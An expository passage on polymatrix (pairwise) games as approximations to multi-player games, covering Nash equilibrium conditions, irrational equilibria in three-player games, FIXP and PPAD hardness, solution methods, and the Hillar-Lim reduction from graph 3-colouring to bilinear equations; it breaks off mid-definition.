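# Polymatrix games as a pairwise approximation to multi-player games, and the computational hardness of multilinear equilibria

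## Games with many players and payoffs that are sums over pairs

A polymatrix game, or pairwise game, is a game for several players in which each pair of players plays a two-player game. Each player picks one strategy to use in all of their two-player games, and their total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from those games. Some real situations have this structure. For example, firms choosing a technology may consider separately how well it works with each trading partner's choice. Most situations with many players do not fit this structure exactly, so a pairwise game can only approximate them, leaving out every effect that three or more players produce jointly. The approximation is useful because it removes most of the multiplication from the equations that describe an equilibrium.

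### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

In a finite game, each of n players chooses one action from a finite list without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives every player's payoff for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is a product with one factor for each player. Player i's expected payoff under a strategy profile x (one mixed strategy for every player) is then

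u_i(x) = Σ_a u_i(a) · x_1(a_1) · x_2(a_2) ⋯ x_n(a_n),

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions a = (a_1, …, a_n) and x_j(a_j) is the probability that player j chooses a_j. If all players but one keep their strategies fixed, this expression is linear in the strategy of the remaining player. Mathematicians call such a polynomial multilinear. The observation is as old as the equilibrium concept itself: Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described the payoffs as "polylinear forms in the probabilities".

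In a three-firm entry game, each firm decides whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1, or −1 if both other firms also enter, and staying out pays 0. If the other two firms enter with probabilities y and z, both enter with probability yz, so entering pays 1 − 2yz on average. A firm that enters with probability x therefore expects x − 2xyz, which is linear in each variable separately but has a term of degree three.

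A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player from which no player gains by changing alone. Checking this seems to require a comparison with infinitely many mixed strategies, but linearity shortens the work. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so it is enough to compare with single actions. From this Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, derived the condition that most algorithms use: a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. Written out, there must be a number w_i for each player i, the player's equilibrium payoff, such that for every action s of that player

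- x_i(s) ≥ 0, and the probabilities of player i add up to 1;
- u_i(s, x) ≤ w_i, where u_i(s, x) is the payoff from playing s while the others follow x;
- u_i(s, x) = w_i whenever x_i(s) > 0.

Given a guess of which actions the players use, the last condition becomes a list of equations. With two players, u_i(s, x) is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the equations are linear. With three players, u_i(s, x) can contain products such as yz, as in the entry game, where a firm that mixes must satisfy 1 − 2yz = 0. With n players, the products can have n − 1 factors.

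A solution always exists, however high the degree. Nash's 1951 proof starts from an arbitrary profile and computes how much each player would gain by switching to each action, counting a loss as zero. It adds these gains to the actions' probabilities and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to 1. This rule is a continuous map from profiles to profiles, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. Such a profile must be an equilibrium. Each player uses at least one action that yields no more than the player's average payoff. That action has zero gain, so the rescaling would shrink its probability if any other action had a positive gain. Its probability does not change, so no action has a positive gain. The proof gives no efficient way to find the profile.

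Many algorithms are designed to find an approximate equilibrium rather than an exact one. A player's regret is the most that player could gain by changing only their own strategy. An approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-Nash equilibrium, is a strategy profile in which every player's regret is at most epsilon.

### The pairwise form

The formal definition of a polymatrix game replaces the large payoff table by many small ones. For every ordered pair of players i and j there is a matrix A_ij, with a row for each action of i and a column for each action of j, that gives the payoff of i in the game against j. The matrix A_ji gives what j receives in the same game, and nothing ties the two together. If x_i is the column of player i's probabilities and x_iᵀ is the same list written as a row, the expected payoff is

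u_i(x) = Σ_j x_iᵀ A_ij x_j,

with the sum over all players j other than i. In the version of Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, a graph records who plays whom, and the sum runs over player i's neighbours only.

The expected payoffs of player i's actions form the vector Σ_j A_ij x_j, in which the strategies of different opponents are added and never multiplied together. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues combine the matrices A_ij into a single square matrix R, with a row and a column for every action of every player. Multiplying R by the vector of all players' action probabilities gives the expected payoff of every action.

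A three-player coordination game shows how much easier the algebra becomes. Each player chooses A or B, and each pair plays the same two-player game, in which both receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. If the other two players choose A with probabilities y and z, a player's expected payoff is 2y + 2z from A and (1 − y) + (1 − z) from B. So A is better when y + z is above 2/3, B is better when it is below, and the two are equally good at 2/3. Everybody choosing A is an equilibrium in which each player receives 4, and everybody choosing B is one in which each receives 2. If all three players mix, any two players' probabilities of choosing A must sum to 2/3, so each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 4/3.

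There are no other equilibria. If one player chooses A for certain, the sum exceeds 2/3 for the other two, so they must choose A as well. If one player chooses B for certain and a second mixes, the third must choose A with probability 2/3. The third is then mixing too, so the second must also choose A with probability 2/3. But then the first player faces a sum of 4/3 and would rather choose A.

The entry game does not fit the pairwise form. When a firm enters, it has four possible payoffs, one for each combination of its two rivals' actions. If these payoffs were sums of one part for each rival, the payoff when both rivals enter plus the payoff when neither does would equal the sum of the two payoffs when exactly one does. The first sum is −1 + 1 = 0, but the second is 1 + 1 = 2. The gap comes from a three-way term, a part of a payoff that depends jointly on three players' actions and cannot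 be written as a sum over pairs. A game with three players and two actions each is pairwise exactly when this gap is zero for every player and each of that player's own actions.

Three-way terms also make a player's expected payoff depend on whether the other players' choices are correlated. If both rivals enter with probability one half, entering yields 1/2 on average when they toss separate coins and 0 when they share one coin. In a pairwise game this correlation would make no difference, because the payoff is a sum over opponents and the expected value of each term depends only on that opponent's own probabilities. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, apply this property to fictitious play, a classical learning rule in which players repeatedly choose best replies to the frequencies of the others' past actions.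 They proved that in pairwise games where only the number of players taking each action matters, a player can record those numbers without tracking who took which action and still compute the same expected payoffs.

Regrets can be compared across games only if payoffs are on a common scale. In the coordination game, if two players choose A and the third chooses B, the third player receives nothing and could have had 4. The regret is therefore 4, and doubling all payoffs would double it. Deligkas and colleagues rescale each player's total payoff so that the worst possible outcome pays 0 and the best pays 1, which brings the regret in the example to 1, the largest possible value. Rescaling each two-player game separately would leave players with many neighbours a wider range of total payoffs, and hence larger regrets, and could change the relative weight of a player's games. The rescaling of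 totals is easy to compute when payoffs are sums over pairs. A player's best total payoff, for example, can be found by summing the best entries against each neighbour for each action, then taking the largest sum. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, note that computing the rescaling is intractable in the worst case when payoffs are sums over larger groups of players.

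### How much smaller the description gets

If each of n players has k actions, there are k^n combinations of actions, and a general game needs a payoff for each player in each combination, or n · k^n entries. A polymatrix game needs one k-by-k matrix for each ordered pair of players, or n(n − 1)k² entries in all.

| Players | Actions each | General form | Pairwise form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
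| 10 | 2 | 10,240 | 360 |
| 10 | 5 | 97,656,250 | 2,250 |

With three players and two actions each, the general and pairwise forms both use 24 numbers. The pairwise form still can't represent every game, because some of its numbers are redundant. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs in one pairwise game and subtracting it from their payoffs in another leaves their total payoffs unchanged. The pairwise form needs fewer numbers than the general form in larger games. Adding an eleventh player multiplies the size of each existing player's table by k in the general form, while in the pairwise form it adds one k-by-k matrix for each existing player and ten for the new player.

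Elena Yanovskaya, of the Leningrad branch of the Central Economics and Mathematics Institute, introduced these games in a four-page article, *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (Janovskaja, 1968). The journal used an older transliteration of her name. In the early definition, every player plays against every other. Later versions use a graph to show who plays whom, and they are easily confused with another family of compactly described games.

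### Graphical games

In *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, a paper from 2001, Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) defined a graphical game as a graph with a player at each node, where each player's payoff table lists only the actions of that player and their neighbours. Payoffs can depend on these actions in any way, whereas a polymatrix game restricts how the effects of different players combine. Kearns and colleagues point out that any finite game is a graphical game on the complete graph. This includes the entry game, which is not a polymatrix game on any graph.

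A polymatrix game can need far fewer payoff entries than a graphical game on the same graph. Suppose a player has nine neighbours and everyone has five actions. In a graphical game, that player's payoff table has 5^10 entries, nearly ten million. In a polymatrix game, the player needs only nine matrices of 25 entries each, or 225 numbers in total.

Ortiz and Irfan work with a family that includes both graphical and pairwise games, in which each payoff is a sum of tables over groups of players of any size. In one of their examples, the payoff of player 5 is a table shared with player 1 plus a table shared with players 2 and 3. The game is not graphical in the narrow sense, because the payoff splits into two tables, and it is not pairwise, because the second table covers three players. Many such forms lie between the purely pairwise form and the full table, so someone who finds the pairwise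 form too crude could keep a few three-way terms.

Restricting the graph makes computation easier mainly when the graph is a tree. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues starts at the leaves. Each player passes one neighbour a table of the pairs of strategies for the two of them that are compatible with equilibrium on the side nearer the leaves. Once the tables reach the root, the algorithm works back towards the leaves, choosing consistent strategies. With strategies rounded to a grid, this finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the graphical game's tables. Those tables are exponential in the number of neighbours, and so is the running time, which makes the algorithm too slow for a player whom a polymatrix game could describe with 225 numbers. Ortiz and Irfan removed this exponential dependence for trees, provided that the number of actions stays below a fixed bound.

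### Linear problems and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Whether an algorithm for games meets this definition therefore depends on how the game is written down. A method that takes time proportional to the size of the general payoff table is polynomial, even if the table has 97 million entries. The requirement is much stricter for a pairwise game with the same players and actions, because the method must run in time polynomial in the length of a description with only 2,250 entries.

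A linear system is a list of equations in which the unknowns are only multiplied by known numbers and added. Gaussian elimination solves it in polynomial time. A linear program adds linear inequalities and a linear expression to maximize or minimize, and it can also be solved in polynomial time. Finding one player's best reply is a linear program in any finite game, because the other players' strategies are then known numbers. The difficulty in finding an equilibrium is that every player's strategy must be a best reply to the others at the same time.

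For pairwise games, the simultaneous problem is a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear equations in nonnegative unknowns that come in pairs, where at least one of each pair must be zero. Each pair consists of the probability x_i(s) of an action and its shortfall w_i − u_i(s, x), the difference between the best action's payoff and its own. An action with a positive shortfall must therefore have probability zero, which is Nash's condition. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) places the best-known algorithm for two-player games, published by Lemke and Howson in 1964, in the same framework. Howson extended the algorithm's pivoting method to pairwise games with any number of players in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games* (1972).

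The only remaining difficulty is the either-or choices. Once we fix which member of the pair is zero for every action, the conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and a linear program can test whether they have a solution. With ten players and five actions each, however, there are 31 possible sets of actions in use for each player and about 820 trillion combinations. Linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients have a rational solution if they have any, so every pairwise game with rational payoffs also has an equilibrium in which all probabilities are rational. This argument fails when the conditions contain products of unknowns.

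A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem. Solving systems of multilinear equations is NP-hard in general, partly because such a system may have no solution, and even deciding whether it has one can be hard. This difficulty doesn't arise for equilibria, because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one. However, deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and its solutions can be checked quickly.

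Finding an equilibrium is therefore a search problem with a guaranteed solution, and such problems have their own complexity classes. Christos Papadimitriou defined one of these, PPAD, in 1994. It consists of the search problems that reduce to a task on a directed graph, which may be exponentially large, where each node has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow. The task is to find another end of a path, given a node with an outgoing arrow and no incoming one. Another end must exist because the path from the given node has to stop somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a high-precision approximate equilibrium of a game with any number of players is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and so is finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. Researchers treat such results as good evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, though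 weaker evidence than NP-hardness.

Computing exact equilibria of games with three or more players belongs to a larger class than PPAD, called FIXP, which contains the problems whose solutions are fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP and proved that computing these equilibria is complete for it, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. They also showed that FIXP shrinks to PPAD if the functions must be piecewise linear, with no multiplication of one unknown by another. The exact version of a problem can also belong to PPAD when the problem always has a rational solution, and *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for proving that it does.

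The division between PPAD and FIXP roughly follows the division between pairwise and general payoffs. Dropping the three-way terms removes the products of unknowns, which eliminates the irrational numbers and the need for FIXP. The either-or choices remain, and pairwise games can simulate circuits, which makes finding their equilibria PPAD-hard.

Two other simplifications often appear alongside pairwise payoffs. If the unknowns no longer have to be probabilities, Nash's theorem no longer guarantees a solution, and the equations may have none. If all players' payoffs must always add up to zero, a pairwise game can be solved as a linear program, as Cai and colleagues proved, but a general three-player game remains hard even with this restriction. Neither simplification implies pairwise payoffs or follows from them.

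Dropping three-way terms changes nothing in a game whose payoffs are already sums over pairs of players. In any other game it changes the payoffs, so an exact equilibrium of the simplified game may leave some player with a large regret in the original. Researchers still use this simplification, including in machine learning, where some training methods replace the interaction of several learners with a local pairwise approximation at each step. What do they gain by keeping only the pairwise terms, and what do they lose?

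## A three-player game whose exact equilibrium is an irrational number

The three-firm entry game has whole-number payoffs, but in one of its equilibria the firms' probabilities of entering are irrational. Let x, y and z be these probabilities. The first firm expects 1 − 2yz from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters for certain if yz is below 1/2, stays out if yz is above 1/2, and mixes only if yz equals 1/2. The other two firms follow the same rule, with xz and xy in place of yz.

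### The seven equilibria

If all three firms mix, their probabilities must satisfy

1 − 2yz = 0,  1 − 2xz = 0,  1 − 2xy = 0.

The first two equations give yz = xz, and z is not zero, so x = y. Similarly, y = z. That leaves 2x² = 1, whose solutions are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Only the positive one is a probability, so in the only fully mixed equilibrium each firm enters with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. This number is irrational because no fraction has a square of 1/2.

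In every other equilibrium, at least one firm enters or stays out with certainty. If one firm stays out, each of the others faces at most one rival, so both enter and earn 1. The third firm would earn −1 by joining them, so it prefers to stay out. This gives three equilibria, one for each firm that could stay out.

In the remaining case, one firm enters for certain and no firm stays out for certain. With x = 1, the second firm compares 1 − 2z with 0 and the third compares 1 − 2y with 0. If either of them also entered for certain, the other would stay out, so both must mix, which requires y = z = 1/2. The first firm then expects 1 − 2 · 1/4 = 1/2 from entering, so it enters. There are again three equilibria, (1, 1/2, 1/2) and its rearrangements, which brings the total to seven.

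An approximate equilibrium with rational probabilities is easy to find. If every firm enters with probability 7/10, entering has an expected payoff of 0.02 and each firm's regret is 0.006. If the probability is 0.7071, the regret is below 0.00001.

### When no equilibrium consists of fractions

Six of the seven equilibria of the entry game use only rational probabilities, so an algorithm that only has to find some equilibrium could return one of those. Nash's 1951 paper contains a game with no such equilibrium, a simplified poker for three players. Each player holds one card, high or low, from a deck with equally many of both, and can pass, open the betting or call. Nash eliminated most of the betting options as unprofitable, which left four probabilities that had to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The equations for them have only one solution in that range, in which the first player opens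 on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.31.

Gaussian elimination and the pivoting methods for two-player and pairwise games only add, subtract, multiply and divide. When the payoffs are rational, these operations produce only rational numbers, so no such method can output an exact equilibrium of Nash's poker game.

A construction by Bubelis lets one choose the irrational number in advance. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) uses it as a building block. In the game that yields 1/√2, player 1 chooses 0 or 1, and players 2 and 3 each choose 0, 1 or 2. The payoffs are as follows.

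- Player 1 gets 0 from choosing 0. Choosing 1 pays 2, 0 or −1, depending on whether player 2 chooses 0, 1 or 2.
- Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 3, and otherwise 0.
- Player 3 gets 1 for choosing the number that follows player 2's in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Player 3 also loses 1 for matching player 2 if player 1 chose 0, and loses 1 for choosing 0 if player 1 chose 1.

Let ξ be the probability that player 1 chooses 0. The contest between players 2 and 3 has an equilibrium only if player 2 chooses 0, 1 and 2 in the proportions ξ² : ξ : 1. Player 1's expected payoff from choosing 1 is then a positive multiple of 2ξ² − 1. If that were positive, player 1 would always choose 1, but then ξ would be 0 and the expression negative. If it were negative, player 1 would always choose 0, but then ξ would be 1 and the expression positive. So 2ξ² = 1, which gives ξ = 1/√2, and the game has no other equilibrium.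 The numbers 2, 0 and −1 are the coefficients of 2ξ² − 1, and changing them gives the roots of other polynomials. Only player 3 has a three-way term, so one such player is enough to make every equilibrium irrational.

### How many fully mixed equilibria a game can have

When each of n players has two actions, a fully mixed equilibrium must satisfy n indifference equations, one per player, in n unknown mixing probabilities. In a pairwise game these equations are linear, so they have exactly one solution except for special coincidences among the payoffs. The game then has one fully mixed equilibrium if every probability in that solution is strictly between 0 and 1, and none otherwise.

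Products of unknowns allow many more. McKelvey and McLennan worked out the maximum in 1997, and Portakal restates it in *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria*. When each player has two actions, the maximum is the number of derangements of the players, which is the number of ways to rearrange n people among n seats so that nobody keeps their own seat. That number is 2 for three players, 9 for four, 44 for five and 1,334,961 for ten.

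Derangements appear because player i's own probability is missing from player i's indifference equation. The payoffs can be chosen so that each equation is a product of simple factors. For three players, take

(y − a)(z − b) = 0,  (x − c)(z − d) = 0,  (x − e)(y − f) = 0,

where a to f are six different numbers between 0 and 1. An equation holds when one of its factors is zero, and that fixes one unknown. No unknown can take two values at once, so the three equations must fix three different unknowns, and none can fix the unknown of its own player. There are two ways to do this. Either the equations fix y, z and x in that order, or they fix z, x and y. Both solutions are probabilities, so both are equilibria.

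The same argument for n players produces one equilibrium for each derangement. Bernstein's 1975 theorem bounds the number of isolated complex solutions using only the list of products that occur in the equations. The factored system reaches this bound, so generic games cannot have more equilibria. The entry game also reaches it, with the solutions 1/√2 and −1/√2, but only 1/√2 is a probability.

With more actions the count grows faster. In Connelly, Galgano and colleagues (2025), in *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2*, an add-on to an algebra program, the count for players with d_1, …, d_n actions is the coefficient of Π_i h_i^(d_i − 1) in the expanded product

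Π_i (Σ_{j≠i} h_j)^(d_i − 1).

For three players with two actions the product is (h_2 + h_3)(h_1 + h_3)(h_1 + h_2), which contains h_1h_2h_3 twice. Applying the formula to other sizes gives these maxima for generic games:

| Players | General game, two actions each | General game, three actions each | Pairwise game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 297 | 1 |
| 5 | 44 | 13,756 | 1 |

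The fully mixed equilibria of a three-player game can also be rational. In *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Turocy (2016) uses an example by McKelvey and McLennan in which each player has two actions. The game has nine equilibria, the most that a game of this size can have if all its equilibria are isolated. Let p, q and r be the players' probabilities of choosing their first action. The first player's indifference condition is (2q − 1)(12r − 3) = 0 and the second player's is (2p − 1)(12r − 4) = 0. Adding the third player's condition leaves two fully mixed equilibria, (p, q, r) = (1/2, 2/5, 1/4) and (2/5, 1/2, 1/3).

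Fully mixed equilibria can also disappear when payoffs change slightly, which matters for anyone who replaces a game with an approximation. In another game with three players and two actions each, the only fully mixed equilibrium has each player choosing each action with probability 1/2. Connelly and colleagues perturb the first player's payoffs by e and show that one of the probabilities, t, must satisfy 12t² + (2e − 12)t + 3 = 0. At e = 0 this equation has a double root, t = 1/2. For e between −3/2 and 0 the game has two fully mixed equilibria, and for any positive e, however small, it has none.

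### FIXP and sums of square roots

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding exact equilibria with three or more players is FIXP-complete. The problem belongs to FIXP because the map in Nash's existence proof needs only arithmetic and a maximum. The harder part of the proof shows that every problem in FIXP can be turned into a three-player game. An efficient method to solve such games exactly would therefore solve all of these problems, including the computation of prices in certain markets.

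A computer cannot print all the digits of an irrational number, so the practical task is to find a point within some distance of an equilibrium. To show that this is hard as well, Etessami and Yannakakis connect it to the sum-of-square-roots problem, which asks whether √d_1 + … + √d_m is at most k, given positive whole numbers d_1, …, d_m and k. This problem comes up whenever a program compares the length of a route between points on a grid with a limit. The two sides may agree to many digits, and nobody has proved that computing a polynomial number of digits is always enough to answer the question. Whether the problem is even in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, has been open since the 1970s.

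The reduction uses copies of Bubelis's construction. For each d_i, one copy makes a player choose an action with probability √d_i/R, where R is large enough to keep these values below 1. Further copies add these probabilities. Merging the many players into three then gives a game with a unique equilibrium, in which two of the first player's actions have probabilities proportional to √d_1 + … + √d_m and to k. A fourth player is added who chooses between these two actions and gets a payoff of 1 for matching the first player, and so chooses the more likely action with probability 1.

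In the unique equilibrium, then, a particular action has probability 0 or 1, depending on the answer to the question about square roots. Estimating that probability with an error below 1/2 is therefore enough to decide the problem. In a three-player variant, the probability is either 0 or close to 1. This reduction is weaker evidence of hardness than a proof of NP-hardness would be, since a fast algorithm for sums of square roots may exist. The best general upper bound in the paper is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

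Etessami and Yannakakis also proved that the problem remains hard even if one already knows which actions the players use. When a three-player game has a unique equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, deciding whether a given action's probability is close to 0 or close to 1 is still as hard as comparing sums of square roots. In a pairwise game, knowing which actions the players use would reduce the task to a linear program.

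Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with some extra property is hard in another way. Schaefer and Štefankovič's *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals* proves that such decision problems are computationally equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Datta's *Universality Of Nash Equilibria* shows that the fully mixed equilibria of a game can form any real algebraic variety (the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations), although for generic payoffs there are only finitely many.

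### Small regret far from any equilibrium

FIXP-completeness concerns exact equilibria and points near them. Finding a profile with small regret is easier and belongs to PPAD. In the entry game the difference hardly matters, since moving the probabilities from 0.7 to 0.7071 both brings the profile closer to the equilibrium and reduces the regret. A profile close to an equilibrium always has small regret, because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, but in some games a profile with small regret can be far from every equilibrium.

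Etessami and Yannakakis build a four-player game in which a profile with almost no regret can be far from the only equilibrium. Squaring 1/2 m times in a row gives t = 1/2^(2^m), and two of the first player's actions have equilibrium probabilities proportional to t and 2t. The fourth player again gets 1 for matching the first player's action, and therefore chooses the second action for certain. Switching to the first action lowers the fourth player's expected payoff by less than t, which is already below 10^−308 when m = 10. But the switch changes the probability of the first action from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance. The game's description grows only polynomially with m while t shrinks doubly exponentially, so even requiring a regret below, say, one in a billion does not ensure that a profile is near the equilibrium.

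In two-player games, for every distance δ there is a regret bound with only polynomially many digits such that any profile with regret below it is within δ of an equilibrium. The proof uses a linear program for the equilibria near a given profile. The same program works for pairwise games, since their actions' payoffs are also linear in the probabilities. Some games with three-way terms have no such bound, so an algorithm that reports a tiny regret may have found a profile far from every equilibrium.

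Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose. Small regret is enough for a player who wants a strategy that rivals cannot improve on by much, but an economist predicting how often firms enter a market needs the probabilities themselves.

### Solving the polynomial systems in practice

Solving multilinear systems is NP-hard in general, but small games are well within reach. A common numerical method is homotopy continuation. It starts from a system f_0 with known solutions and deforms it gradually into the system f_1 that one wants to solve, for example by

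f_t = (1 − t) f_0 + t f_1,

while t moves from 0 to 1. At each small step the program corrects the solutions so that they still satisfy the equations. Datta points out in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* that games suit this method well, because finding a starting system is normally the hardest part. For games, a factored system like the one above will do, and its solutions can be read off. Following its two solutions to the entry game leads to 1/√2 and −1/√2.

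Portakal applied the method to a game with three players and three actions each. The program followed ten paths and found ten solutions. Two of them were real, and only one of those had no negative probabilities. Its probabilities are all rational, and the first player chooses the three actions with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The other nine paths led to no equilibrium, and there is no way to tell in advance which paths are useless.

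That waste matters little with ten paths, but a game with ten players and two actions each can require 1,334,961 paths. Faster algebra does not remove this obstacle. The symbolic method in *A parametric representation of totally mixed Nash equilibria* runs in time polynomial in the number of actions and the number of fully mixed equilibria of a generic game, and the number of equilibria is itself enormous.

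All of this covers only fully mixed equilibria, in which every action has positive probability. To find the others, a solver must also set some probabilities to zero and solve the resulting smaller systems. Turocy ran several programs from Gambit, a game theory software package, on the example with nine equilibria. The program that goes through all sets of actions found the seven that are not fully mixed, then got stuck on the full system, and Turocy stopped it. It relied on a polynomial solver from the early 1990s. A path-following program, the global Newton method, found both fully mixed equilibria and five others, but it cannot guarantee a complete list.

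*A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) implements a method that Robert Wilson outlined in 1971 for finding a single equilibrium. The method fixes the actions of all players but one, finds that player's best reply, and then frees the others one at a time, following a path of solutions at each stage. The program does its algebra exactly and returns an irrational number as a finite description, such as "the root of 2x² − 1 between 0 and 1", rather than as a decimal.

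The tests covered games with 3 to 7 players and 2 to 4 actions each, with a limit of five minutes per run. Fargier and colleagues first removed the games that had an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. On the rest, trying sets of actions in order of size was faster for up to six players with two actions each, and path-following was faster with three or more actions each. With five players and three actions each, there are 7^5 = 16,807 combinations of sets to try.

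*Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (Gemp, 2024) changes the game before solving it. Each player receives a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which moves every equilibrium into the interior, where all probabilities are positive. Standard matrix computations (eigenvalues and singular values) then solve the resulting polynomial equations. A parameter τ controls the trade-off between accuracy and difficulty. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player has k actions, that player's regret in the original game is at most τ · k · ln k, and the equations have degree (n − 1)/τ. For three players with two actions each, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 takes equations of degree 56. With τ = 1, the equations become linear for two-player and pairwise games, but the regret bound for two actions is then about 1.39, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed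 1 with these payoffs.

The running time of these methods depends more on how many players interact directly than on the total number of players. Fargier and colleagues proved that, for generic payoffs that are sums over groups, their algorithm's running time is singly exponential in the total number of actions but doubly exponential in the size of the largest group. Small groups should therefore make it much faster. In their experiments with groups of three, however, using this structure was no faster than writing out the full payoff table, apparently because the extra variables it required offset the time saved.

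## Bilinear equations that encode the colouring of a graph

A proper 3-colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Hillar and Lim (2009) used this problem in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* to prove that solving multilinear equations is NP-hard. For any graph, they constructed a system of equations that has a solution exactly when the graph has a proper 3-colouring, so a fast method for solving such systems would also colour graphs quickly. The equations multiply at most two unknowns together.

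### Colours as cube roots of unity

The three colours are the complex numbers whose cube is 1, namely 1, α = −1/2 + i√3/2 and α² = −1/2 − i√3/2. Each vertex i has an unknown x_i, and the equation x_i³ = 1 would force it to be a colour. To keep the degree at two, Hillar and Lim add an unknown y_i for each vertex and a single unknown z for the whole graph, and require

x_i y_i = z²,  y_i z = x_i²,  x_i z = y_i².

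Every term has degree two, so setting all unknowns to zero always gives a solution, and multiplying a solution by a constant gives another one. We therefore ask whether a nonzero solution exists. In such a solution z is not zero, because otherwise the last two equations would make every x_i and y_i zero. We can then rescale the solution so that z = 1. This gives y_i = x_i² and x_i y_i = 1, and hence x_i³ = 1.

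The condition on edges comes from the identity

x_i³ − x_j³ = (x_i − x_j)(x_i² + x_i x_j + x_j²).

The left side is zero because both cubes are 1. If the two colours differ, the first factor on the right is not zero, so the second must be zero. If the colours are the same, the second factor equals 3x_i², which is not zero. So x_i² + x_i x_j + x_j² = 0 holds exactly when vertices i and j have different colours. One equation per vertex is enough, setting the sum of these expressions over all neighbours of i to zero. The sum is 3x_i² times the number of neighbours that share i's colour, so it is zero only if there are none. A graph with n vertices gives 4n equations in 2n + 1 unknowns.

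The solutions are complex numbers, but strategies and payoffs are real, so we write each unknown as a + ib, with a and b real. Each quadratic equation then splits into two real equations, one for its real part and one for its imaginary part, and both are quadratic in the new unknowns. This doubles the number of equations and unknowns, which does not affect NP-hardness.

The difficulty of deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a solution depends on which numbers are allowed. If the unknowns must be whole numbers, no algorithm can decide this for every system. Whether such an algorithm exists for rational numbers is a long-standing open problem, as *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) notes. Algorithms exist for real numbers, but they are slow.

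### A graph with four vertices

Hillar and Lim work out an example with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 3–4. Only the edge 2–4 is missing. They keep z real and write x_i = a_i + ib_i and y_i = c_i + id_i. Each vertex then contributes six real equations:

- a_i c_i − b_i d_i = z² and b_i c_i + a_i d_i = 0;
- c_i z = a_i² − b_i² and d_i z = 2a_i b_i;
- a_i z = c_i² − d_i² and b_i z = 2c_i d_i.

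In this example each edge has its own pair of equations:

- a_i² − b_i² + a_i a_j − b_i b_j + a_j² − b_j² = 0;
- 2a_i b_i + a_i b_j + a_j b_i + 2a_j b_j = 0.

That makes 24 + 10 = 34 equations in 17 unknowns. Hillar and Lim want as many unknowns as equations, for a reason related to eigenvectors, so they add 18 unknowns t_1, …, t_18 and the equation t_1² + … + t_18² = 0. A sum of real squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the new unknowns don't affect the others. The system now has 35 equations in 35 unknowns.

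With z = 1, the system has six solutions, one for each proper colouring. Vertices 1 and 3 are neighbours, so they must have different colours. Vertices 2 and 4 are both joined to 1 and 3, so they must have the remaining colour. There are three choices for vertex 1 and then two for vertex 3. One solution is x_1 = α², x_2 = 1, x_3 = α and x_4 = 1. For the edge 1–2, the real equation becomes −1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 0 and the imaginary one becomes √3/2 − √3/2 + 0 = 0.

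Adding the edge 2–4 gives two more equations. In the solution above, x_2 and x_4 are both 1, so the new real equation would require 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The other five solutions fail in the same way, since four vertices all joined to each other need four colours. The enlarged system therefore has no nonzero real solution.

### From quadratic to bilinear equations

These equations contain squares, whereas a multilinear equation may contain only products of unknowns that belong to different players. Hillar and Lim therefore turn to a problem that they call tensor bilinear feasibility. A tensor is an array of numbers with three or more indices, as a matrix is an array with two. Given a tensor with entries a_ijk, the problem asks whether there are three vectors u, v and w, none of them zero, such that

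- Σ_jk a_ijk v_j w_k = 0 for every i,
- Σ_ik a_ijk u_i w_k = 0 for every j,
- Σ_ij a_ijk u_i v_j = 0 for every k.

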